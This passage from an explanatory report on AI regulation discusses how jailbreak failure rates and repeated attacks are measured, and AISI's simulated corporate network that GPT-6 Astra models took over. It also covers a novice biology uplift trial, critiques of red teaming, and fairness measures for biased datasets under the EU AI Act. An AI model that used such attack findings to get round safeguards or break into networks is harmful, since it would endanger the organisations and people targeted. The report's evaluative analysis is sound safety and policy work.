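The code does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk. Each developer defines its own risk tiers, explains why they are adequate and adds an "appropriate" safety margin. Its estimate of the risk can be a probability or a word such as "moderate". The AI Office could dispute a bad justification, but it would be challenging the developer's judgment rather than showing that a model had exceeded a legal limit.

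### Failure rates and repeated attempts

The simplest result of a test is a failure rate, the number of failures divided by the number of trials. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%.

Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt gets through with probability $p$, independently of the others, the model blocks all of $k$ attempts with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

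$$P(\text{at least one failure in } k \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

With three tries, this gives about 23% for Astra and 79% for Sol. With fifty, it gives 99% for Astra and practically 100% for Sol. The improvement is thus worth a lot if the company bans an account after a few suspicious requests, and very little if attackers can keep going. (The calculation treats every request as equally likely to get through. If Astra always answered 8.5% of the requests and never answered the rest, repeating one request would achieve nothing, and attackers would have to vary them.)

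The number of tries can greatly change the measured success rate. AISI, for example, recorded a 78% success rate against GPT-5.3-Codex with up to 200 tries at each request. If every try had the same chance of success, that chance was about 0.75%, because $1-(1-0.0075)^{200} \approx 0.78$. A tester who tried each request once would then have recorded more than 99% refusals.

The same applies to tests of what a model can do. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluator's account, reports that average success on one set of simulated attacks rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. On another set, Astra solved 20 of 22 challenges at least once. A count of challenges solved at least once means little without the number of attempts, because a model that succeeds on one attempt in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Such a count can still be more useful than an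 average for judging danger, because an attacker may need only one success.

The same calculation applies to inspectors. If a software bug spoiled 10% of the runs in an evaluation, five random samples would include at least one spoiled run only 41% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and it probably should.

Some attacks take days of skilled work, so measuring expert hours to the first failure makes more sense than counting attempts. The attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex showed that this measure depends heavily on who the experts are. A regulator that used it would have to specify the experts' skill as well as the hours, perhaps by first checking that they could break an older model.

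Coverage is the share of the relevant possibilities that testers have tried. With 10 harms, 20 languages and 15 methods of attack, there are 3,000 combinations, so a team that tries 600 has covered 20%. Testers can make many attacks and still have poor coverage. Feffer and colleagues describe an Anthropic exercise that produced 38,961 attacks, in which some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to elicit. The percentage also depends on which possibilities are listed. Nobody has a complete list of the ways to attack a language model, and a developer can raise its coverage by leaving untried combinations off its list.

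### What a clean record proves

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and finds no failures. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

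If a model completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, the bound is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that. To support a claim of at most one failure in a million uses, the developer would need about three million clean trials.

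The rule also applies to hours of testing. If experts find no failures in 3,000 hours, failures could still occur as often as once every 1,000 hours. Five hundred equally skilled attackers would put in 1,000 hours by working two hours each.

All of this assumes that trials are independent and that later uses resemble them. That may be roughly true of a tool that reads scanned invoices, if the developer tests it on a random sample of its customers' invoices. It is not true when people are trying to break the model. A failure rate is an average,

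$$p = \sum_x q(x)\,f(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the chance that the model fails on input $x$, and $q(x)$ is how often that input turns up. A tester measures the average for one choice of $q$. Attackers change $q$. They learn from each refusal, move towards whatever seems to work and tell other people when they find it.

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 in the tester's mix defeats the safeguards. A run of 1,000 tests would miss it about 90% of the time, and the developer would then report an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. If somebody posts the prompt online and it makes up 1% of the next million uses, the model fails 10,000 times, though the bound implied at most 3,000. The statistics were correct for the mix of prompts the developer tested. More random trials from that mix would not fix this, so testers also need people or programs that search for failures as attackers would.

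### A simulated company network

On 1 December 2026, AISI published the results of Zero Energy, its hardest test of hacking ability so far. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. In April, a model had for the first time completed one of AISI's earlier ranges, a small and weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new range has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

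The range imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems are separate, and it has protections such as encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated machine for privileged administrators. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that each model started on a computer with network access but no login for the company's systems. It had to recover, without hints, an encoded administrator password that would give it control of the research systems.

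GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges.

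Twelve runs may seem few, but the rule of three also works in reverse. A model with a success rate of 78% would win all 12 runs only about 5% of the time, so the true rate on this range is probably higher than that. (At such small numbers the exact formula is better than $3/n$, which would give 75%.)

The result is strong evidence of what the model can do without its safeguards, which AISI had switched off, so it gives no failure rate for the public product. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. A Windows feature that protects passwords was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and entirely on the company's premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services.

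The models were supposed to break into the company's outward-facing machines before they could reach the protected ones, but a mistake in the router's configuration let them skip that stage by sending traffic that appeared to come from inside the network. The test therefore shows that the models could take over a well-secured network from a better starting position, which real attackers sometimes get by stealing an employee's login, but not that they could have got in from outside. Assuming that Sol had the same advantage, the error has little effect on the comparison between models, because Sol still failed.

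Other limits may have led the test to understate the risk. The models might have done better with more computing time, better tools or a human adviser, and AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. AISI concluded that its findings support OpenAI's own "Critical" cyber rating for both models. That seems justified, although the evidence is better for what the models can do inside a network than for their ability to carry out a complete attack.

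### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested people rather than models. Lawmakers worry that chatbots will help amateurs make biological weapons. Models do very well on written biology questions, but a written benchmark can't measure the manual skill that growing cells also requires.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading language models and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety filters. Participants worked alone on five tasks that imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They got goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The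 main outcome was completion of the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three. The first rate was 0.79 times the second, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no significant effect, but its results are compatible with language models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. A trial would need about 250 to 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

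The results show some signs of a modest benefit from language models. In the group that had them, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

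This result is much closer to the harm that legislators care about than a benchmark score is. The models' excellent written answers did not greatly improve lab work, at least for novices working alone for eight weeks. The trial is much less reassuring about experienced biologists, teams, or the models of December 2026, which are far better than those it tested.

Such trials are slow, which is a problem for any law that relies on them. The laboratory work finished in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. The EU code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, half the time the laboratory work alone took. A developer could run human trials on one model and use faster tests to judge whether the next is much more capable, but it would then be relying again on the uncertain link between test scores and what people can do.

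### Security theatre

Feffer and colleagues published the best-known criticism of red teaming in early 2024. They examined a large body of research and six exercises, including tests of GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. The exercises differed in their aims, testers and resources, and there was no standard for reporting them. The organisers of only three had published examples of the harmful behaviour they found. Feffer and colleagues concluded that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safe without making them safer.

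They accepted that companies may use red teaming effectively in private, but objected to letting the mere fact of an exercise settle questions about safety. That objection still applies to a law that requires testing without specifying the threat or what follows from a failure. They also proposed questions for organisers to answer, covering the version tested, the testers' resources, the threshold of acceptable risk and who is responsible for repairs. The EU code now requires answers to most of these, but lets the developer set the threshold.

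The best argument for testing is that developers fix what testers find. OpenAI reports that it checks GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, and that it then ran new automated attacks on the repaired model. The model's failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is consistent with the repairs working. However, OpenAI chose the requests, and a model can improve on known attacks while remaining vulnerable to new ones. It would be more convincing to compare how many hours an outside team needs to make the model fail for the first time before and after the repairs.

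Tests can also help people who have no control over the model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by urging organisations to reassess their defences, a step that would have been worthwhile even if OpenAI had changed nothing.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current practice concentrates on technical weaknesses in models and neglects the wider systems and decisions around them, and that red teaming is only a small part of the tools people need. This is fair, and it is a reason to require other safeguards while keeping the tests.

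Legal penalties could make the tests worse. Feffer and colleagues cite a warning from earlier work on computer security that red teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about the weaknesses they find. As with binding safety plans, a company that is penalised for the faults it finds has a reason to look less hard. The sensible approach is to penalise a developer for failing to test, hiding results or leaving serious faults in place, not for finding faults. Outside evaluators help because the developer has less control over how hard they look.

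### The comparison with bank stress tests

Bank stress tests are a model of testing that has consequences. In early 2009, during the financial crisis, American regulators tested the 19 largest bank groups and found that ten of them together needed about $75 billion more capital, the money that absorbs a bank's losses before its depositors and other creditors lose anything.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, still tests large banks. It writes a scenario for a severe recession, which in 2025 included unemployment of 10% and a fall of about a third in house prices. It then uses its own models and the banks' data to estimate each bank's losses. The main measure is the ratio of the bank's highest-quality capital to its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. If a bank starts at 12% and would fall to 9% in the scenario, it needs a buffer of those three percentage points plus a year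 of planned dividends. If the dividends come to half a point, then

$$\text{required ratio} = \underbrace{4.5\%}_{\text{basic minimum}} + \underbrace{(12\%-9\%)+0.5\%}_{\text{stress buffer}} = 8\%.$$

The very largest banks must add a surcharge. A bank that falls below its requirement faces automatic limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses.

| Feature | American bank tests | EU code for AI models |
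|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The regulator writes it | The developer writes it, within broad categories |
| Measure | Capital ratio, the same for every bank | The developer's own risk tiers |
| Tester | The regulator | The developer and, usually, outside evaluators |
| Consequence | A higher capital requirement | No release until the developer judges the risk acceptable |

Regulators could set test scenarios for AI models fairly easily, as they do for banks. AISI has already run three models on a range that their developer did not design, and it expects to test other companies' models. Keeping the scenarios useful is harder. A severe recession remains a demanding test for a bank from year to year, but AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and two models solved it the first time they were tested. The range can no longer show which of two stronger models is more capable. A statute would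 have to let a regulator replace the tests, because any particular test it named would soon be out of date.

American banks sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024 because they could not see or challenge the stress-test models that determined their capital requirements, and in 2025 the Fed proposed to publish them. But a bank that knows the models can rearrange its portfolio to do well on the test. Similarly, an AI developer that knows the test tasks can train on them, deliberately or by accident. A regulator could publish its methods and retired tasks while keeping the current tasks confidential.

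A common measure is harder to find. Banks have decades of data on how many borrowers default when unemployment rises, and they can measure every loss in money. Nobody has comparable data linking an AI model's score on a hacking test to damage to hospitals. Even with much better data, bank stress tests have gone badly wrong. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed a European test in July 2011 and needed a government rescue that October.

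A bank's capital absorbs losses from any cause, including causes the regulator did not imagine. AI has no real equivalent, because a safeguard against one danger, such as cyberattacks, does not protect against another, such as biological weapons. Insurance could compensate some victims of an AI disaster, but it would not prevent one.

The automatic link between a result and a consequence looks easier to transfer. For example, a regulator could decide in advance that any model that can take over its current range in more than half of runs may go only to vetted customers until the safeguards have withstood a set number of hours of expert attack. Five straight successes would be good evidence that a model is over this limit, because a model that succeeds in only half of its runs would do that about 3% of the time. Showing that a model is safe takes far more testing. To establish a failure rate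 of no more than one in a million, testers would need three million trials without a failure, and even those would not cover an attacker who deliberately searches for the exception.

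## What counts as bias in a dataset

Testing a dataset for bias is harder than checking whether a model took control of a test network, because people disagree about what counts as bias. Suppose a company wants to train a screening tool on its records of 100 past applicants. It hired 36 of the 60 applicants in group A (60%) and 12 of the 40 in group B (30%). Whether the records are biased depends largely on why the rates differ, which the records don't show.

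### Four kinds of dataset bias

*It's complicated* (Meding, 2025), a study of the AI Act's discrimination rules, mentions schemes that divide data bias into two, five and twenty-one categories. Four categories are enough to show that the remedy for a bias depends on its cause.

Unrepresentative sampling means a dataset contains too few people from some group. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified a person's sex from a photograph. The worst misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The researchers couldn't see the companies' training data, but lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one widely used public set of face photographs and 86% of another. A developer can fix this kind of bias by collecting more photographs of the underrepresented group.

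Labels are biased when the answers a model learns to copy are unfair. In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a program to choose which applicants to interview. Its developer had adjusted it until it agreed with the staff's choices at least 90% of the time. The staff had marked down women and people with non-European names, so the program did too. In 1988, Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that the school had discriminated. More applicant records would not have removed the bias, because the same staff would have marked them the same way.

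Measurements can be less accurate for some groups even when the sample and the labels are sound. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, and skin pigment can distort the reading. In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood tests in American hospitals. Among patients with apparently acceptable readings of 92–96%, the blood tests showed dangerously low levels, below 88%, in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients. A model trained on oximeter readings could therefore underestimate how ill some Black patients are.

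Bias is hardest to define when a dataset accurately records the effects of past injustice. In 2022, the median white family in the United States had about $285,000 in wealth and the median Black family about $45,000, partly because lenders and government agencies refused for decades to support mortgages in Black neighbourhoods. A credit model may correctly learn that people with few savings are more likely to miss payments. It will then reject a larger share of Black applicants than of white applicants, even though the data contain no measurement or labelling errors.

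These credit records are an unbiased description of who repaid. Meding cites a distinction between biased training data and "unequal ground truth", and adopts a European Commission definition of bias as "systematic and repeatable errors" that create unfair outcomes. The credit records contain no errors and are biased only compared with a world in which the applicants' grandparents could have bought houses, for which nobody has data. It seems clearer to call the records accurate and ask whether a lender may fairly use them for this decision.

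Accurate data may not protect a company legally. In France, Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers to women 93% of the time and advertisements for mechanics to women 6% of the time, though the advertisements did not target either sex. Meta argued that its algorithms look for the people most likely to be interested, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine. The algorithms may well predict correctly who will click, but equality bodies in the Netherlands and France still found in 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements was discriminatory (Napolitano, 2026, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*). Meta rejected the French decision.

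Any of the four causes could produce the same hiring rates, 60% and 30%, among the 100 applicants. Group B's applicants might all have come through one poor agency, recruiters might have undervalued them, they might have taken a timed test in their second language, or they might have had less chance to train for the job.

### Statistical bias, unequal performance and discrimination

A statistician calls a dataset biased if estimates from it are wrong in a consistent direction. A dataset can be free of this problem and still produce a model that works badly for a minority. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a perfectly representative sample of 10,000 people includes 500 of them. Training reduces the average error, so the model can score well by fitting the other 9,500. To make the model perform equally well for both groups, a developer may need to make the data less representative by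 including extra members of the minority.

Unlawful discrimination is a separate category, which EU law divides into direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination occurs when "one person is treated less favourably than another" because of a protected attribute such as sex or race. Meding stresses that it doesn't require intent. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a group. For example, a rule against employment gaps disadvantages women. An employer can justify such a rule by showing that it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate means.

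American law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment, which usually requires intent, from disparate impact, which does not. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but the order did not repeal the statute that lets employees sue.

Correcting an unequal effect can itself be unequal treatment. If the company lowered the pass mark for group B, it would hire more people from that group but would be judging applicants by their group. The legal challenge to Colorado's AI law includes equal-protection arguments of this kind.

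Discrimination can also appear only when two attributes are considered together. For example, a tool could select men, women, younger applicants and older applicants at the same 40% rate, but select only 30% of older women. Meding notes that it is still unclear how far the EU's Court of Justice recognises this as a distinct form of discrimination.

### Measuring bias in the 100 applications

The simplest measure compares selection rates:

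$$\text{selection-rate ratio} = \frac{12/40}{36/60} = \frac{0.30}{0.60} = 0.5$$

Under a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, though it doesn't prove discrimination. Chance is an unlikely explanation here, because two groups with the same prospects would produce a gap this wide less than 1% of the time. The ratio is much less reliable for smaller groups. If only four of the applicants were disabled, hiring one more of them would raise their hiring rate by 25 percentage points.

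The other common measures depend on who could do the job. Suppose an assessor later examines all 100 applicants and judges 30 in group A and 12 in group B to be qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and hired | 27 | 9 |
| Qualified but rejected | 3 | 3 |
| Unqualified but hired | 9 | 3 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 21 | 25 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of qualified people whom the company rejected, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified people whom it hired. Error rates are equal when both rates are the same across groups. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of hired people who were qualified.

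| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| FNR | 3/30 = 10% | 3/12 = 25% |
| FPR | 9/30 = 30% | 3/28 ≈ 11% |
| PPV | 27/36 = 75% | 9/12 = 75% |

Some tools give a score instead of a yes or no. Such a score $S$ is calibrated if it means what it appears to mean in each group, so that 70% of the people who score 0.7 are qualified:

$$P(\text{qualified} \mid S=s,\ \text{group A}) = P(\text{qualified} \mid S=s,\ \text{group B}) = s$$

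For a yes-or-no decision, the nearest equivalent is equal PPV.

The company's past decisions had equal PPV for both groups but unequal error rates and selection rates. The company could therefore report that its hires from both groups were equally likely to be qualified, and leave out that it rejected qualified people from group B two and a half times as often as those from the other group. Meding calls choosing a favourable measure in this way "fairness hacking".

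A real company usually wouldn't have the assessor's table. It learns how the 48 people it hired performed, but not how the 52 it rejected would have performed, so it can't calculate either error rate directly. If it relies on recruiters' ratings to decide who was qualified, it builds any prejudice in those ratings into the measure of fairness.

These measures also require a decision and a right answer, and a chatbot that drafts reference letters and recipes provides neither. Meding reports that some researchers have adapted the usual measures to language models, while others argue that such models cannot be fair.

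### Why the measures conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a tool that predicts rearrest, made different errors for Black and white defendants. Among those who were not rearrested, it had rated about 45% of Black defendants as higher-risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Its maker replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2016) and Alexandra Chouldechova (2017) proved that a tool generally can't have both equal error rates across groups and scores that mean the same chance of rearrest for each group.

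Chouldechova's argument takes a few lines. In a group of $n$ people, let $p$ be the share who are qualified, known as the base rate. A tool correctly selects $pn(1-\text{FNR})$ of them. For every correct selection it makes $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones, by the definition of PPV. Dividing the number of wrong selections by the $(1-p)n$ unqualified people gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR}).$$

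If PPV and FNR are the same for both groups and $p$ is not, the false positive rates must differ. In the example, the base rates are 30/60 = 0.5 and 12/40 = 0.3. Suppose the company's new tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 for each group. Then

$$\text{FPR}_A = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} \times 0.7 = 0.30, \qquad \text{FPR}_B = \frac{0.3}{0.7} \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} \times 0.7 \approx 0.13.$$

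An unqualified person in group A is more than twice as likely to be recommended as an unqualified person in group B. The developer could adjust the tool so that the false positive rate was 0.3 for both groups and the false negative rate stayed at 0.3. But then only 50% of the people it recommended from group B would be qualified, against 70% from group A, and employers might learn to distrust its recommendations for group B.

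Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. If scores are calibrated, their average in each group equals the base rate $p$. Suppose that qualified people score $x$ on average in both groups and unqualified people score $y$. Then $p = px + (1-p)y$, which rearranges to

$$y = \frac{p}{1-p}(1-x).$$

This can't hold for two different values of $p$ with the same $x$ and $y$ unless the tool predicts perfectly ($x=1$ and $y=0$). *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) derives both results from a single theorem.

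The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the tool makes no mistakes. Chouldechova's equation also permits a tool that misses some qualified people but never selects an unqualified one, though this is hardly more realistic than a tool that makes no mistakes. Otherwise, a developer has to give up at least one measure. *Maximal Fairness* (2023) examined seven common measures and found twelve combinations that a tool can satisfy together, but to which none of the other measures can be added. Seven of these combinations contain two measures and five contain three.

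*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, 2023) argues that the conflict between fairness measures matters less in practice. If people accept small gaps between groups, many models can satisfy equal false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values, even when base rates differ moderately. However, *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) proves that a model can come close to satisfying calibration and two limits on unequal errors only if it is close to perfect, though the proof does not show exactly how close.

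In the example, the gap between the groups' false positive rates depends on how accurate the tool is. At a PPV of 0.7, the gap is 17 percentage points. If PPV and FNR can each differ between the groups by five points, in whichever direction narrows the gap, it is still about 11 points. At a PPV of 0.9, the false positive rates are about 8% and 3%, so the tool would pass if a regulator allowed a five-point gap. It would fail if the regulator applied a four-fifths ratio to error rates, because one rate is still more than twice the other, as it is at any PPV below 1.

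*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* suggests requiring calibration from the scores and equal error rates from the yes-or-no decisions based on them. No single output then has to meet both requirements, but the PPV of the decisions will still differ between the groups. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) asks whether fairness demands calibration at all. If calibration is only a kind of accuracy, giving some of it up disadvantages the employer but is not unjust to applicants.

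The theorems also assume that the labels are correct. If the assessor overlooked eight qualified people in group B, group B's true base rate is 20 out of 40, the same as group A's, and the conflict disappears. A developer should check the labels before deciding which measure to give up. If the base rates do differ, equal false negative rates are probably most important in hiring, because the harm falls on qualified applicants whom the tool misses. In a criminal court, false positives matter more, because they can keep people in jail who would not have offended.

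### What Article 10 requires

The AI Act doesn't define bias or choose among these measures. Several phrases in Osborne Clarke's text of Article 10 only partly settle what counts as bias.

| Wording | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Biases "likely to" harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination | Developers must look for harmful biases, not every imbalance | How probable and how serious the harm must be |
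| "Appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate them | A developer can't find a bias and ignore it | How much may remain |
| "Sufficiently representative" | The data must suit the people on whom the system will be used | How closely, and for which groups |
| "To the best extent possible" free of errors and complete | Developers can't leave errors that they could easily fix | What counts as possible, and at what cost |

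In the sentence on data quality, "to the best extent possible" qualifies the requirements that data be free of errors and complete, but not the requirement that it be representative. A developer can excuse missing entries by showing that it had no way to fill them in. It can't use the same excuse for a hiring dataset with hardly any women, though it can argue that the dataset is "sufficiently" representative. It may also combine datasets, so adding a second one with more women could make up for the shortage.

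The article also requires developers to record where the data came from and what they assume the data measure. They must take account of the place and setting of use, so CVs from Denmark may not be enough for a tool sold in Portugal. They also need to watch for outputs that become later inputs. A hiring tool trained on the 48 people in the example might recommend mostly group A, and next year's records would then contain even fewer successful applicants from group B. Article 15 separately requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce this risk as far as possible.

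Developers have to mitigate only the biases they have identified, so here too they have some reason not to search thoroughly. A cursory search would breach the duty to examine the data, but a regulator would have to show that a proper search would have found more.

The article is hard to apply to accurate records of an unjust past. Such records can be representative and free of errors, so altering them may make them less accurate or representative. Yet the duty to look for bias depends on likely consequences, and accurate data can lead to indirect discrimination, which is unlawful if the employer or lender cannot justify it. A developer may therefore have to predict its customers' legal defences to know whether its dataset contains a bias that it must mitigate.

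### The European standards

Technical standards are supposed to fill some of these gaps. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that once the EU's Official Journal lists a harmonised standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards through a joint committee.

Only one standard, EN 18286, has reached that stage. It covers a company's quality-management system and appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard published in support of the Act. The draft failed to win enough national votes in a consultation that ended in January and drew 1,288 comments, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the trade-union confederation ETUC helps to produce.

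Two drafts matter more for Article 10. The dataset quality draft, prEN 18284, defines ways to measure whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. The bias draft, prEN 18283, covers both biased data and bias from the algorithm's design. Napolitano reports that the bias draft opened for public comment in October. EN 18286 took almost nine months to reach the Official Journal after its consultation ended. If the bias standard moves at the same speed after a consultation of about three months, it will reach the Official Journal in the autumn of 2027, weeks before Article 10 starts to apply to hiring and credit tools.

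According to the bias draft, a developer cannot optimise all the measures at once. Napolitano reports that the draft requires developers to identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The list includes sex, race, language, birth and property, although a credit model that ignored property would be of little use. For each risk, the developer chooses and justifies a measure, and must set its tolerance for error before testing. It records all this in a "bias profile". The draft requires tests of the data and the system's output, but only recommends tests of what happens to people afterwards.

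In the hiring example, the developer could choose equal PPV with a tolerance of five percentage points, and would have to explain why it considered that measure more important than the 15-point gap in false negative rates. Fixing the choice in advance makes fairness hacking harder but doesn't prevent it, since a developer can run informal trials first and then choose a measure it expects to pass. As with a safety framework under California's SB 53, the company largely writes the rule it must follow. The authorities can read the bias profile and object to a poor justification, but Napolitano points out that the people affected have no right to see it.

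The draft's scope may also leave out bias that the developer or deployer wanted. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the project, describes the subject as including bias "unwanted" by the developer and deployer according to their specification of the system. An employer might specify that it wants people who can work nights, which would disadvantage many parents. Discrimination law would still apply to that requirement, but on a literal reading the employer wanted the resulting difference, so the standard might not help anyone assess it.

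*Standardised bias?* argues that bias is too contested for standards bodies to reach an easy consensus. Their work is also hard to follow from outside because drafts in progress are confidential. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Commission was asked in November to make the process more open. More openness would be useful because the choice between equal positive predictive value and equal error rates is partly political, but it would not produce a measure that everyone accepts.

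### Collecting sensitive data to find bias

A company that doesn't know which applicants belong to group B can't calculate any of these measures. Deleting protected attributes from a dataset therefore hides unequal outcomes without preventing them. A developer could guess ethnicity from names and addresses, but wrong guesses would make the comparison less accurate.

EU data protection law lets companies record sex and age under its ordinary rules, but forbids them to process "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The original AI Act created an exception for developers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus moved it to Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to developers of other AI systems and models. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation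 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits and could unfairly exclude some groups. The lawmakers also wanted developers of high-risk systems to be able to use the exception before Article 10 applies, so they can prepare.

Article 4a allows this processing only where it is "strictly necessary", and sets six conditions:

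- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The company limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms in place of names.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first.
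- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Some of these conditions make it harder to measure bias. On a literal reading, the ban on access by other parties would stop a company from giving the data to an outside auditor. Deletion protects people from later misuse of their data, but it also stops the company from repeating the measurement on the same people when it updates the model. The company would have to collect the data again and show again that it needed them.

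The standards bodies have not explained how to judge necessity. Davenport, in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, says the working group he convenes left out the original exception because it is a permission rather than a requirement, because the committee lacked earlier work and expertise to draw on, and because nobody knew how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary". A developer therefore has to decide for itself when synthetic data would be good enough, and a regulator may later disagree.

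In January 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, commented on an earlier draft of Article 4a. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) supported the wider exception in principle, because uncorrected bias can harm far more people than the test itself. But it objected that the draft required the processing to be "necessary" in some cases and "necessary and proportionate" in others. It called for strict necessity throughout, and for the exception to be limited to biases serious enough to justify using such sensitive data. It also found the draft unclear about whether the newly covered companies had a duty to look for bias or only permission to do so.

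Lawmakers accepted much of this. The final text requires strict necessity in every case, covers only the kinds of harmful bias named in Article 10, and states that the wider exception creates no duty to look for such bias. It doesn't set a separate threshold for how serious the harm must be.

Developers of high-risk systems will have a good argument for using the exception, because Article 10 requires them to examine their data for bias. An employer that uses a hiring tool has no such duty. If it collects data on applicants' ethnicity to check the tool and gets one of the six conditions wrong, a data protection authority could penalise it, so a cautious employer may well decide not to check.

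## Whether bias can be removed from training data

Article 10 of the EU AI Act calls for "appropriate measures" to address bias that a developer finds in its data, but it doesn't name any. Developers have six main methods, illustrated here with the 100 past applications. The company hired 36 of 60 applicants from group A (60%) and 12 of 40 from group B (30%).

| Method | What the developer does | Main weakness |
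|---|---|---|
| Collect more data | Adds further applicants from group B | If recruiters still hire 30% of them, the gap stays |
| Resample | Copies seven of B's hires and seven of A's rejections; deletes seven of A's hires and seven of B's rejections | Copies contain no new information |
| Reweight | Makes some records count for more in training | Proxies for the group remain |
| Relabel | Marks B's seven strongest rejected applicants as hired and A's seven weakest hires as rejected | Somebody has to judge who was strongest |
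| Filter | Deletes suspect records, such as those of one prejudiced recruiter | May delete much of what the data contain about group B |
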